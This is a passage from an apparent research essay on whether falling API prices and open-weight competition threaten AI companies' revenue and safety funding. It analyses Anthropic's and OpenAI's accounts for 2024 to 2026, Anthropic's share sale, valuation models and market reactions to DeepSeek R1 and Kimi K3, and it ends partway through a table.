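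Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) states that Google's customers used 7 billion tokens a minute through its API. Its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) gives a figure of 16 billion, a 2.3-fold increase in about six months. For the company in the example, that much growth would keep gross profit level if price and serving cost both fell by 56%, or if price fell by 34% and serving cost stayed the same. Much of Google's growth probably had little to do with price, since models improved and more businesses adopted them, so it is weak evidence about elasticity. But a company whose sales are growing this fast for other reasons can afford large price cuts.

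### How much pressure comes from open-weight models

In 2025, OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, and $0.39 for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model. Sonnet cost five times as much, but Aubakirova and colleagues' figures imply that users also ran about twice as many tokens through it, and so spent nearly ten times as much on it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also a closed model, cost $0.15, less than half the price of DeepSeek V3, so some of the pressure on prices came from competition among companies selling closed models.

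Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Most of that growth came from Chinese models, which rose from as little as 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Open-weight models' share of customers' spending was much smaller. If their tokens cost a fifth as much as closed models' tokens on average, a third of the tokens would account for about 9% of spending.

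More than half of the use of open-weight models was for roleplay and storytelling, where companies selling closed APIs had less business to lose than in professional work. These shares come from one platform and leave out models that companies run on their own computers, so they may understate how many businesses have switched. They are also a year old, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

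*Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed models, depending on the task. By October 2026 the gap had almost closed on at least one security benchmark, whose tasks include writing rules to detect attacks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that the best open-weight and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each measure, where a perfect score is 1. The typical closed model still did better than the typical open-weight model on four of the five measures. Results on one specialized benchmark may not carry over to other work.

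Even a weaker model can take sales from a better one if it is much cheaper. On Amazon's own coding test, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo, and a developer can check the results automatically, for example by running software tests. The developer could give 100 tasks to Ergo for $10, then pass the 35 failures to Opus for $35. Anthropic would receive $35 instead of the $100 it would receive if Opus attempted every task.

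The calculation changes when failures are expensive and hard to catch. If each failure takes up an hour of an engineer's time, worth $100, 100 tasks cost $3,510 with Ergo alone and $1,600 with Opus alone, including the engineer's time. The customer saves money with Opus even though the model itself costs ten times as much. Open-weight models therefore put the most pressure on prices for work that is cheap to check. Programming is often cheap to check, and programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter in 2025.

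### Which income depends on API prices

The companies also sell access to their models without charging per token. A fall in API prices affects this income later, or hardly at all.

| Income | What the customer pays for | Effect of lower API prices |
|---|---|---|
| API sales | Tokens | Immediate |
| Business contracts | Accounts for staff, or an agreed amount of use | Mostly at renewal |
| Subscriptions | A month's access | Small, unless rivals lower their fees |
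| Advertising | Usually clicks | Very small |

A business with a one-year contract may have to wait until the contract expires before it can demand a lower price. If a quarter of an AI company's contracts come up for renewal every three months, a price cut takes a year to reach all of them.

With subscriptions, the company can gain when computing gets cheaper. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and costs $8 to serve. If the cost per request halves and usage stays the same, monthly profit rises from $12 to $16. It returns to $12 if the subscriber then makes twice as many requests. A rival could still push the fee down by offering a cheap chatbot based on an open-weight model.

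At OpenAI, businesses and consumers each brought in about half of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said business sales had doubled since the second quarter and consumer sales had risen by 20%, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Business sales therefore grew from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer sales from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion. API sales are only part of business sales, which also include products such as Dots, a platform for AI agents.

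OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, whose fees make up most of its consumer income. Its advertising business is still small, with annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August (财新网, *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元*, 2026). That is about $0.25 billion a quarter, or 2.5% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic is probably more exposed to API prices than OpenAI. Many business customers pay for what they use, and Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in the business AI market in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026). Anthropic's revenue includes sales of Claude through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the same mix of customers would look different in their accounts.

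Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, is the least exposed to falling API prices. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.6 billion, including $63.4 billion from Google Search and related services and $30.7 billion from Google Cloud, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud also rents out computing, so Gemini API sales are only part of its revenue. Alphabet's 350 million paid subscriptions come mainly from YouTube and Google One, its storage service.

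Advertisers pay Google for clicks, regardless of token prices. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the cost per click rose 4%. Together, these increases come to about 12%, which matches the growth in search revenue. Google also uses its own models to answer search queries, so cheaper computing lowers the cost of those answers without lowering what advertisers pay.

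For a company without a search business, the effect of falling API prices on gross profit depends heavily on how much of its revenue comes from API sales. Suppose API sales bring in a quarter of the invented company's $10 billion in revenue, and API prices fall by 30% while volume, serving costs and all other income stay the same. Gross profit falls from $6 billion to $5.25 billion, compared with $3 billion if all prices fell by that much. If the company draws the same amount of capital and spends the same share on safety, its safety budget falls from $0.50 billion to $0.47 billion, or to $0.45 billion if API sales bring in half of revenue. The loss would be larger if business customers used the lower API prices to negotiate cheaper contracts.

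## What pays the costs of Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that covers more of its spending with gross profit is more exposed to falling prices. In 2025, customers covered about a sixth of the spendable budget at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and investors covered the rest. By the third quarter of 2026, customers covered about 95% at Anthropic but less than 25% at OpenAI.

### Safety work before there were sales

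OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no legal structure it knew of would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. It therefore capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit.

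OpenAI's new arm intended to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products." It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It had about 100 staff in three areas, one of which was safety. Investors and the nonprofit's earlier backers must have paid nearly all of the staff's salaries.

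Anthropic also did safety research before it had much to sell. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

These early years are good evidence that investors will pay for safety work at a company with hardly any customers. But the sums were small by today's standards. OpenAI had 40 times as many staff by the end of 2025. Companies may find it harder to raise tens of billions of dollars a year on a promise of distant returns than to raise enough to pay a hundred people.

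*Core views* also explains why Anthropic's safety research is expensive. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Those who study a model's inner workings need the model itself, so API access to another company's model is not enough.

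If this is right, safety research depends on spending outside the safety budget. In a bad year, a company could pay all its safety staff in full and still harm their research by not training a new frontier model for them to study.

The essay doesn't explain why Anthropic sells products, but a later company document does. *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, calls commercial success central to the company's mission and adds that it "allows us to do research on frontier models." This comes close to the claim that safety budgets depend on revenue. However, growing sales also make it easier to attract investors, so commercial success could pay for research through either revenue or investment.

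### The accounts from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's figures come mostly from its prospectus. OpenAI has not filed a public one, so its figures come mainly from press reports of documents it gave to shareholders. A tilde (~) marks an estimate, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| $ billion | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 | Anthropic first half of 2026 | Anthropic Q3 2026 | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | OpenAI Q1 2026 | OpenAI Q3 2026 |
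|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.4 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Serving costs | – | ~2.9 | ~3.6 to 5.4 | – | 2.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 | – |
| Gross margin | – | ~37% | ~67% to 78% | – | 35% | 33% | 39% | – |
| Research computing | – | ~4.4 | ~3.6 to 5.4 | – | – | ~13 | – | – |
| Staff | – | ~2.9 to 5.3 | – | – | 0.7, without shares | ~7.3 | 2.3 in shares alone | – |
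| Operating result | −3.0 | −8.1 | Loss in Q1, profit in Q2 | −0.6 | – | −20.9 | −9.3 | −10.9 before pay in shares |
| Cash used | – | – | None (gained 3.9) | – | – | 8.5 (forecast) | 3.7 | – |
| Capital raised | – | ~33 since founding | ~107 | – | – | – | ~65 since mid-2025 | – |
| Cash held at end | – | 20.3 | 131.7 | – | – | – | Over 73 | – |

For Anthropic, Nolan gives the operating losses for 2024 and 2025, and 金融界's *现金储备远超美国几乎所有公司* (2026) gives cash and computing costs for the first half of 2026. The range for serving costs in that half assumes that customers' requests used 40% to 60% of the computing. Third-quarter revenue comes from Anthropic's highlights for investors.

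OpenAI's 2025 gross margin appears in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026). The first-quarter figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

The table leaves out net losses, which are much larger than operating losses and can be misleading because they include non-cash charges. OpenAI's net loss in the first quarter of 2026 was over $21.3 billion, but $12.4 billion of that came from revaluing investors' rights, and no money left the company. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of about $23 billion in the third quarter, of which almost $22 billion was a non-cash charge.

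Anthropic cannot have burned $42 billion in cash in 2025, because it had raised only about $33 billion by the end of that year and still held $20.3 billion. Nolan wrongly describes the company's $42 billion net loss for the year as burned cash.

Sevilla and colleagues' figures make it possible to check the reported $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025:

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | $ billion | How estimated |
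|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, including free users | 8.8 | Revenue less a 33% gross margin |
| Research computing | 13.2 | Serving assumed to take 40% of all computing |
| Staff | 7.3 | 6.0 in shares, plus salaries and benefits for 3,000 people |
| Sales and marketing | 1.0 | 2024 costs, growing in line with revenue |
| Offices, legal and administration | 1.1 | 2024 costs, growing 1.8-fold |
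| Microsoft's share of revenue | 2.6 | 20% of revenue |
| Total | 34.0 | |

The exact match is partly luck, since several rows are rough, but it suggests that no large cost is missing. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's research spending at $15 billion, below the $19 billion from dividing its costs as Anthropic did. At $15 billion, the estimated safety budget of $0.22 billion to $1.88 billion would be 1% to 13% of research spending.

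### What fraction customers covered

With the operating loss as capital drawn, as in the invented company, gross profit supplied these fractions of the spendable budget in 2025:

Anthropic: gross profit = 4.6 − 2.9 = 1.7, and 1.7 / (1.7 + 8.1) = 17%

OpenAI: gross profit = 13.1 − 8.8 = 4.3, and 4.3 / (4.3 + 20.9) = 17%

| Company and period | Gross profit, $ billion | Capital drawn, $ billion | From gross profit | From capital |
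|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | At most 0.4 | 3.0 | At most 12% | At least 88% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 17% | 83% |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 8.3 to 9.4 | None | 100% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 8.5 to 12.8 | 0.6 | 94% to 96% | 4% to 6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4.3 | 20.9 | 17% | 83% |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 19% | 81% |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 2.6 | 12.4 | 17% | 83% |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 3.9 | 13.2 | 23% | 77% |

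The range for Anthropic's third quarter assumes a gross margin between 50% and 75%. This assumption barely affects the result because the operating loss was so small relative to revenue. For OpenAI's second and third quarters, the table assumes that gross margin and stock-based compensation stayed at their first-quarter levels of 39% and $2.3 billion.

Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), which is based on a reading of the whole prospectus. It had a small operating loss in the third quarter, when it rented a lot of computing power at high short-term prices. OpenAI has had an operating loss in every period for which the table has a figure. Investors therefore paid for most of both companies' work, including safety, in 2025. They still pay for most of OpenAI's work, but not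 most of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's ratio of total computing spending to revenue confirms the change without any estimate of serving costs. For each dollar of revenue, the company spent about $6 on computing in 2024, $1.59 in 2025, 72 cents in the first quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second. When total computing costs are less than half of revenue, customers can pay for both the research computing and a large staff.

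Anthropic made this change while the price of a given level of AI ability was falling several-fold a year. Its revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was more than six times that of all of 2025, which makes it hard to argue that cheap models have already cut into its research money, though gross profit might have grown more if prices had held up.

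The fraction of OpenAI's spendable budget that customers covered depends more on definitions. The company spent about $4 billion in 2025 serving free ChatGPT users. Treating that as marketing instead of a serving cost raises gross profit to $8.6 billion and the fraction to 29%. Counting Microsoft's share of revenue as a cost of sales, as standard accounting would, lowers gross profit to $1.7 billion and the fraction to 8%. Investors paid for at least 70% of the budget either way.

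Customers' share of the funding looks larger when measured in cash. OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, far less than its operating loss of $9.3 billion. Gross profit of $2.2 billion was therefore 38% of the cash available for everything except serving costs. Share-based pay explains $2.3 billion of the difference between the operating loss and the cash used. The remaining $3.3 billion probably includes bills that OpenAI had recorded but not yet paid, and advance payments from customers.

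The cash measure shows how soon a company will run out of money. The operating loss is a better guide to who bears the cost, because it includes the cost of shares given to staff, which reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company.

If gross profit had halved in 2025 while each company drew the same amount of investor capital and spent the same share of its budget on safety, either company's safety budget would have fallen by about 9%. At third-quarter levels, the same loss would cut OpenAI's safety budget by 11% and Anthropic's by 47%. Because Anthropic now earns more from customers, its safety budget is about five times as exposed to such a loss as it was a year earlier, unless the company makes up the difference from its reserves.

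### Whether customers repay the research

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns a gross profit of $4 billion the following year, while the company spends $8 billion on its successor. The model has earned twice its development cost, but the company is still $4 billion short that year. On this account, revenue from customers covers the cost of past research, while investors fund the increase in research spending.

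Sevilla and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. They counted all of OpenAI's sales in those four months because the company doesn't publish separate accounts for each model. Revenue was about $6 billion and computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. The gross profit covered about 40% of that spending before a new model replaced GPT-5.

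Across the estimated gross margin range of 25% to 45%, GPT-5's gross profit would be between $1.5 billion and $2.7 billion, which is less than the $5 billion in research spending counted against it. How much of that spending to attribute to GPT-5 is harder to determine. Some of the research will also help OpenAI build later models, and counting only part of the $5 billion would bring GPT-5 closer to breaking even. But the $5 billion covers only four months and leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 drew on.

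Comparing a whole year's research spending with the next year's gross profit avoids some of these choices. Anthropic spent an estimated $7.1 billion on research in 2025 and made a gross profit of $10.9 billion to $12.7 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025 and made a gross profit of about $8.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, assuming a 39% gross margin throughout. Gross profit also has to cover sales staff and offices, so these figures overstate how much both companies have available for research. Even so, Altman and Amodei's account now fits Anthropic fairly well, while OpenAI's 2026 gross profit will probably fall somewhat short of its 2025 research spending.

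If this account is correct, losing investors' support would threaten the growth of research more than its current level. Anthropic could pay for a safety team of the current size with money from customers if it stopped increasing its training runs every year. OpenAI would have to cut existing work.

### Pay in shares

OpenAI gave its staff $6 billion in shares in 2025. It employed 3,000 people in the middle of the year and 4,000 at the end, so the average award was worth between $1.5 million and $2 million. Sevilla and colleagues put the average base salary at $310,000, or about $430,000 with benefits. About four fifths of the average employee's pay therefore came in shares.

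If safety researchers' pay has the same mix, company stock covers most of the half of the safety budget that goes to staff. Existing shareholders fund this by giving up part of the company, so it takes no cash from customers or investors. The researchers accept the shares because they expect other investors to value them.

Paying researchers partly in shares gives investors an influence on safety work that doesn't appear in cash accounts. A researcher might receive $400,000 in salary and benefits and $1.6 million in shares each year. If the share price halves, the same number of shares is worth $800,000 less. The company can make up the difference with more shares or cash, or risk losing the researcher to a rival. If a fall in API prices led investors to value the company less, its safety team could therefore cost more cash, even if the company had plenty of money in the bank. The company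 would need to compensate capabilities researchers in the same way, which would strain the whole research budget.

### Capital raised, including Anthropic's share sale

OpenAI held $17.5 billion in cash and securities in the middle of 2025 and expected to use $8.5 billion of cash over the full year, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Reportedly Rakes In Revenue Of Over $4B In H1*, which relays a report by The Information. It had used $2.5 billion of that in the first half, as Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, reported. If it met its forecast, it used another $6.0 billion by December and then $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To end that quarter with $73 billion, it must have brought in about $65 billion from investors and lenders in nine months:

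73 − 17.5 + 6.0 + 3.7 = 65.2

Anthropic's holdings rose by $111.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its own operations brought in $3.9 billion of that, so by the same method about $107 billion came from other sources. The largest part was a $65 billion funding round that valued the company at $965 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026).

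Anthropic needed none of this money for current costs in the half-year when it raised it. By mid-2026 it had spent about $9 billion of the money it had raised privately since its founding in 2021, and still held the rest. It also has $6.2 billion of debt, so it may have used up to $16 billion of outside money. Its gross profit in six months was almost as large as the amount investors and lenders had supplied for spending in more than five years.

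Anthropic then sold shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*), and trading began the next day. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million of the shares and received about $2 billion. Anthropic sold the other 956.4 million and raised $79.4 billion before fees.

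In June, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the cost of training models drives companies like hers to go public (PYMNTS, *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*, 2026). The accounts support this if "training" includes future training. Although $79.4 billion would cover 35 years of losses at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's contracts require it to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure in the next 12 months, about as much as it would spend in total over a year at its third-quarter rate.

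Most of the new money thus appears to be for growth that Anthropic has already ordered. The company buys computing 12 to 18 months ahead and records the cost only on delivery, so its current operating result, which is close to zero, excludes the cost of the much larger operation it has committed to.

Anthropic raised nearly all of its capital by selling shares, so investors cannot demand it back after a bad quarter. They can sell their shares to someone else, which lowers the share price but does not reduce the company's cash. Money from past rounds is therefore a more reliable source for a safety budget than money a company has yet to raise, although managers can still spend it on something else.

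### Is OpenAI's growth stalling?

OpenAI's revenue averaged $4.4 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025, then rose to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6.7 billion in the second (up 18%) and $10.0 billion in the third (up 49%). A Fortune headline in December 2026 described the company's revenue growth rate as reportedly stagnating, but the quarterly figures up to September do not show this. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

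OpenAI's revenue growth may have slowed during the third quarter. Its annualized revenue, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12, reached $40 billion in July, according to Sacra, an investor research firm. That equals $10 billion a quarter, the same amount OpenAI took in from July to September. If both figures measured the same thing, monthly revenue would have been flat after July. But companies calculate annualized revenue in different ways, so the figures may not be comparable, and Sacra also reports strong growth up to the middle of August.

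If revenue leveled off at $10 billion a quarter, gross profit would stay near $3.9 billion while OpenAI's computing contracts grew. Investors would then have to cover a rising share of its budget. OpenAI already expects to need them for years. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the company forecast using $278 billion more cash than it generates between 2026 and 2030. The $73 billion it held in March would last about 16 months at the forecast's average rate.

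### How long the cash would last if gross profit halved

According to Phillips, Anthropic was likely to have about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the share sale. The next table shows how long each company's money would last at its recent gross profit and at half that, if revenue and all other costs stayed constant and it raised no new capital.

| Case | Cash, $ billion | Used per quarter now, $ billion | Used if gross profit halves, $ billion | Lasts now | Lasts if gross profit halves |
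|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 costs | 200 | 0.6 | 4.8 to 6.9 | Over 80 years | 7 to 10 years |
| Anthropic, with next year's computing contracts | 200 | 6.5 | 10.8 to 12.9 | 8 years | 4 to 5 years |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 cash use | 73 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 years | 4 years |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 loss before pay in shares | 73 | 10.9 | 12.9 | 20 months | 17 months |

OpenAI used $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter and had a gross profit of $2.2 billion. If it lost half of that profit, it would use another $1.1 billion a quarter, or $4.8 billion in total, and $73 billion would last about 15 quarters.

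The second row assumes that over the next year Anthropic spends the contracted $70 billion on computing and another $24 billion, close to its second-quarter rate, on everything else. This is more realistic than the first row, but it is unfair to Anthropic, which ordered the computing to sell more. The fourth row treats all of OpenAI's third-quarter loss before share-based pay as cash, which probably overstates how much cash the company is using. OpenAI's $73 billion also dates from March, and the company will have spent some of that money since.

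Halving gross profit would shorten the time before OpenAI runs out of cash by only about a fifth, because customers pay for so little of its spending. The company depends on raising more capital whether or not prices fall. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's committed computing costs at $15 billion in 2026 and $80 billion in 2028, more than the company had in the bank in March.

Anthropic would go from nearly covering its costs with revenue to losing $5 billion or more a quarter. It could afford those losses for several years without raising money from investors, and a safety budget of around $1 billion a year would be a small part of its spending.

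Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly. The company disclosed that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop buying at any time. If revenue fell, its managers would have the money to continue safety work, but they would also have to honor computing contracts and answer to new shareholders.

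## What makes investors supply capital

OpenAI already depends on new investment, and Anthropic might again if its gross profit stayed low. The capital claim therefore depends on whether investors would keep supplying money if API prices fell. Investors buy shares for future profits, so a price cut matters to them only if it changes the profits they expect.

### What future profit is worth today

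Investors prefer a dollar today to a dollar in ten years, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime and the later one may never arrive. They account for this with a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At a discount rate of 15%, a profit of $115 next year is worth $100 now.

Suppose a company makes no profit for five years, makes $100 billion in year six, and then increases its profit by 5% a year. Profit here means the cash left after all costs, including research and safety. Write P for the profit in year six, r for the discount rate and g for the growth rate. Then, in billions of dollars:

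value today = P / (r − g) / (1 + r)⁵ = 100 / (0.15 − 0.05) / 1.15⁵ = 1,000 / 2.01 ≈ 497

Dividing by r − g gives $1,000 billion, the value all profits from year six onward would have at the end of year five. Dividing that by 1.15⁵ gives its value today.

If the $100 billion profit is a 25% margin on revenue of $400 billion, and investors come to expect a margin of only 12.5%, the expected profit halves and so does the company's value, to about $249 billion. The company can still raise money, but its existing owners give up a larger stake. To raise $30 billion, it would have to give new investors 6% of the shares if the whole company, including the new money, is worth $497 billion, and 12% if it is worth $249 billion.

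A temporary price war reduces the company's value much less than permanently thin margins would. Extra losses of $5 billion a year for five years have a present value of about $17 billion, or 3% of the company's value. Investors therefore have to judge whether a fall in API prices is temporary or permanent.

### What the present valuations assume

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, ran this kind of calculation backward. Peterson started with the valuations from two funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May, and worked out how much revenue each company would need in ten years' time to justify its valuation. The margin in the table is the percentage of revenue a company keeps in cash after operating costs, taxes and investment, once its business has matured.

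| Discount rate | Mature margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten, $ billion | Anthropic's revenue in year ten, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| 15% | 40% | 797 | 879 |
| 10% | 25% | 571 | 638 |
| 10% | 40% | 347 | 386 |

OpenAI's revenue, which ran at a rate of $40 billion a year in the third quarter, would have to grow about ninefold to reach the lowest figure in the table and 33-fold to reach the highest.

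Today's sales hardly affect these results. If the companies started with twice the revenue and the same margins, they would need only 2% to 3% less revenue in year ten. About three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash that the companies would generate after year ten. Peterson also tested a case in which OpenAI uses up its forecast $278 billion in the first five years. The revenue it needs in year ten then rises 24%, from $1,321 billion to $1,632 billion. A few bad years therefore need not deter investors, so the capital claim is correct on that point.

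Long-run margins matter far more. At a 15% discount rate, OpenAI needs two thirds more revenue if its long-run margin is 25% than if it is 40%. Cheap open-weight models could reduce this margin if they remain available.

Much of the revenue would also have to come from the API. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business accounts would bring OpenAI about $53 billion a year. API sales would have to supply another $295 billion, even with a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin. Growth in use may not produce that much revenue. On Vercel, a cloud platform, customers' token use on OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at published prices grew by only about 15%.

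The companies could earn money in ways that depend less on API prices, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps discover or stakes in businesses that use AI. Peterson finds public signs of such plans but few terms or amounts. For scale, the consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion in cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either AI company would need to generate each year in the most demanding case in the table.

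The banks and investors who valued Anthropic before its share sale multiplied its forecast revenue by a number taken from comparable companies, according to Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. They used a forecast of $190-200 billion for 2028, and looking two years ahead is unusual. Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price was 7.5 to 7.9 times that forecast.

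If competition lowered API prices enough to cut the 2028 forecast by a fifth, and investors still paid the same multiple, the valuation would also fall by a fifth, to $1.2 trillion. Wang reports that investors were betting on wider margins as Anthropic grew, so they would probably pay a lower multiple as well.

### A small chance of a very large profit

The case for independence begins with a different picture of what investors are buying. Suppose they see a 15% chance that the company builds far more capable AI and becomes worth $3,000 billion, and an 85% chance that it becomes an ordinary software business worth $100 billion. Its value today, with both amounts already in today's money, is:

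0.15 × 3,000 + 0.85 × 100 = 450 + 85 = $535 billion

The ordinary business is by far the more likely outcome but accounts for only 16% of the company's value. If low API prices halve the value of that business, the company's total value falls by $42.5 billion, or 8%. Raising $30 billion then means selling 6.1% of the shares instead of 5.6%, and few owners would cut research to avoid that difference.

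*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) proposes a similar split for companies that rebuild themselves around AI. It adds the value of the existing business to the probability-weighted value of possible AI outcomes. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) explains why even an unlikely outcome could raise share prices substantially. AI shares would pay off if AI displaced many people's income, so investors may pay extra for them as a form of insurance. In the paper's model, a 1% chance of such a sudden change makes the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly double that of other shares. The risk that very powerful AI would kill everyone offsets part of this effect, because investors would not be alive to receive the payoff.

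However, open-weight competition could also shrink the large outcome. A company that built far more capable AI would earn $3,000 billion only if it could charge for that AI for long enough. If a rival released a similar model for free a few months later, customers would receive most of the benefit. The next table shows how much difference this makes.

| Change | Value, $ billion | Fall | Shares given up to raise $30 billion |
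|---|---|---|---|
| None | 535 | – | 5.6% |
| Ordinary business is worth half as much | 493 | 8% | 6.1% |
| Chance of the large outcome drops from 15% to 10% | 390 | 27% | 7.7% |
| Large outcome is worth half as much | 310 | 42% | 9.7% |
| Both outcomes are worth half as much | 268 | 50% | 11.2% |

If profit halves in both outcomes, the company loses the same share of its value as the ordinary company in the earlier example did when its margin halved. A small chance of a huge profit therefore protects investment from falling prices only if the forces that make today's models cheap would not do the same to far more capable models.

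Open-weight releases may stop before they reach that point because, as Peterson notes, developers may keep their best models private once they catch up with the frontier. Running a very capable model for millions of customers would still take enormous computing power. An AI company that automated its own research might also get so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

An AI company may not collect the profits from its models even if no competitor offers a similar model for free. OpenAI used GPT-5 to propose experiments in protein production, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The companies reported cutting the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the income. Companies that own laboratories, factories or sales networks may be able to keep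 much of the value AI adds to their business.

The argument for independence is hard to refute or to rely on, because nobody can observe the 15% or the $3,000 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the economic case for artificial general intelligence rests less on proven abilities than on long-term financial speculation. If so, investors could revise their estimates sharply in response to almost any news, including news about prices.

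### Investors' reactions to slower growth and cheaper rivals

Anthropic's prospective shareholders took a great interest in its quarterly sales, which suggests that they cared about more than the prospect of far more capable AI. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that the company disclosed fast but slowing revenue growth at a private meeting before the share sale, and that some attendees left expecting it to have to restrain its valuation target. Financial results may have influenced OpenAI's investors too. Fortune (2026) noted in June that OpenAI's shares were reportedly less in demand among private buyers, while reports also described its finances as weaker than Anthropic's.

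Investors have also discussed cheap models directly. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic called customers' growing concern about their spending on Claude a risk worth monitoring. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can afford to offer powerful open models cheaply because it makes its money from chips. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but that business customers who have built Claude into their software and compliance procedures would find it costly to leave.

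These comments show that investors pay attention to the ordinary business, but not how much weight they give it. An investor who hopes for far more capable AI might also watch sales growth, as a sign of which company is likely to build it first.

### The market falls after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematical and scientific tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported training costs far below the usual estimates for leading models. Share prices moved a week later, after others had tested the model and it was clearly popular.

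*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares that fall with the one after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table shows the changes between the closes on January 24 and 27, 2025, and between the closes on July 15 and 17, 2026.

| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
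| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
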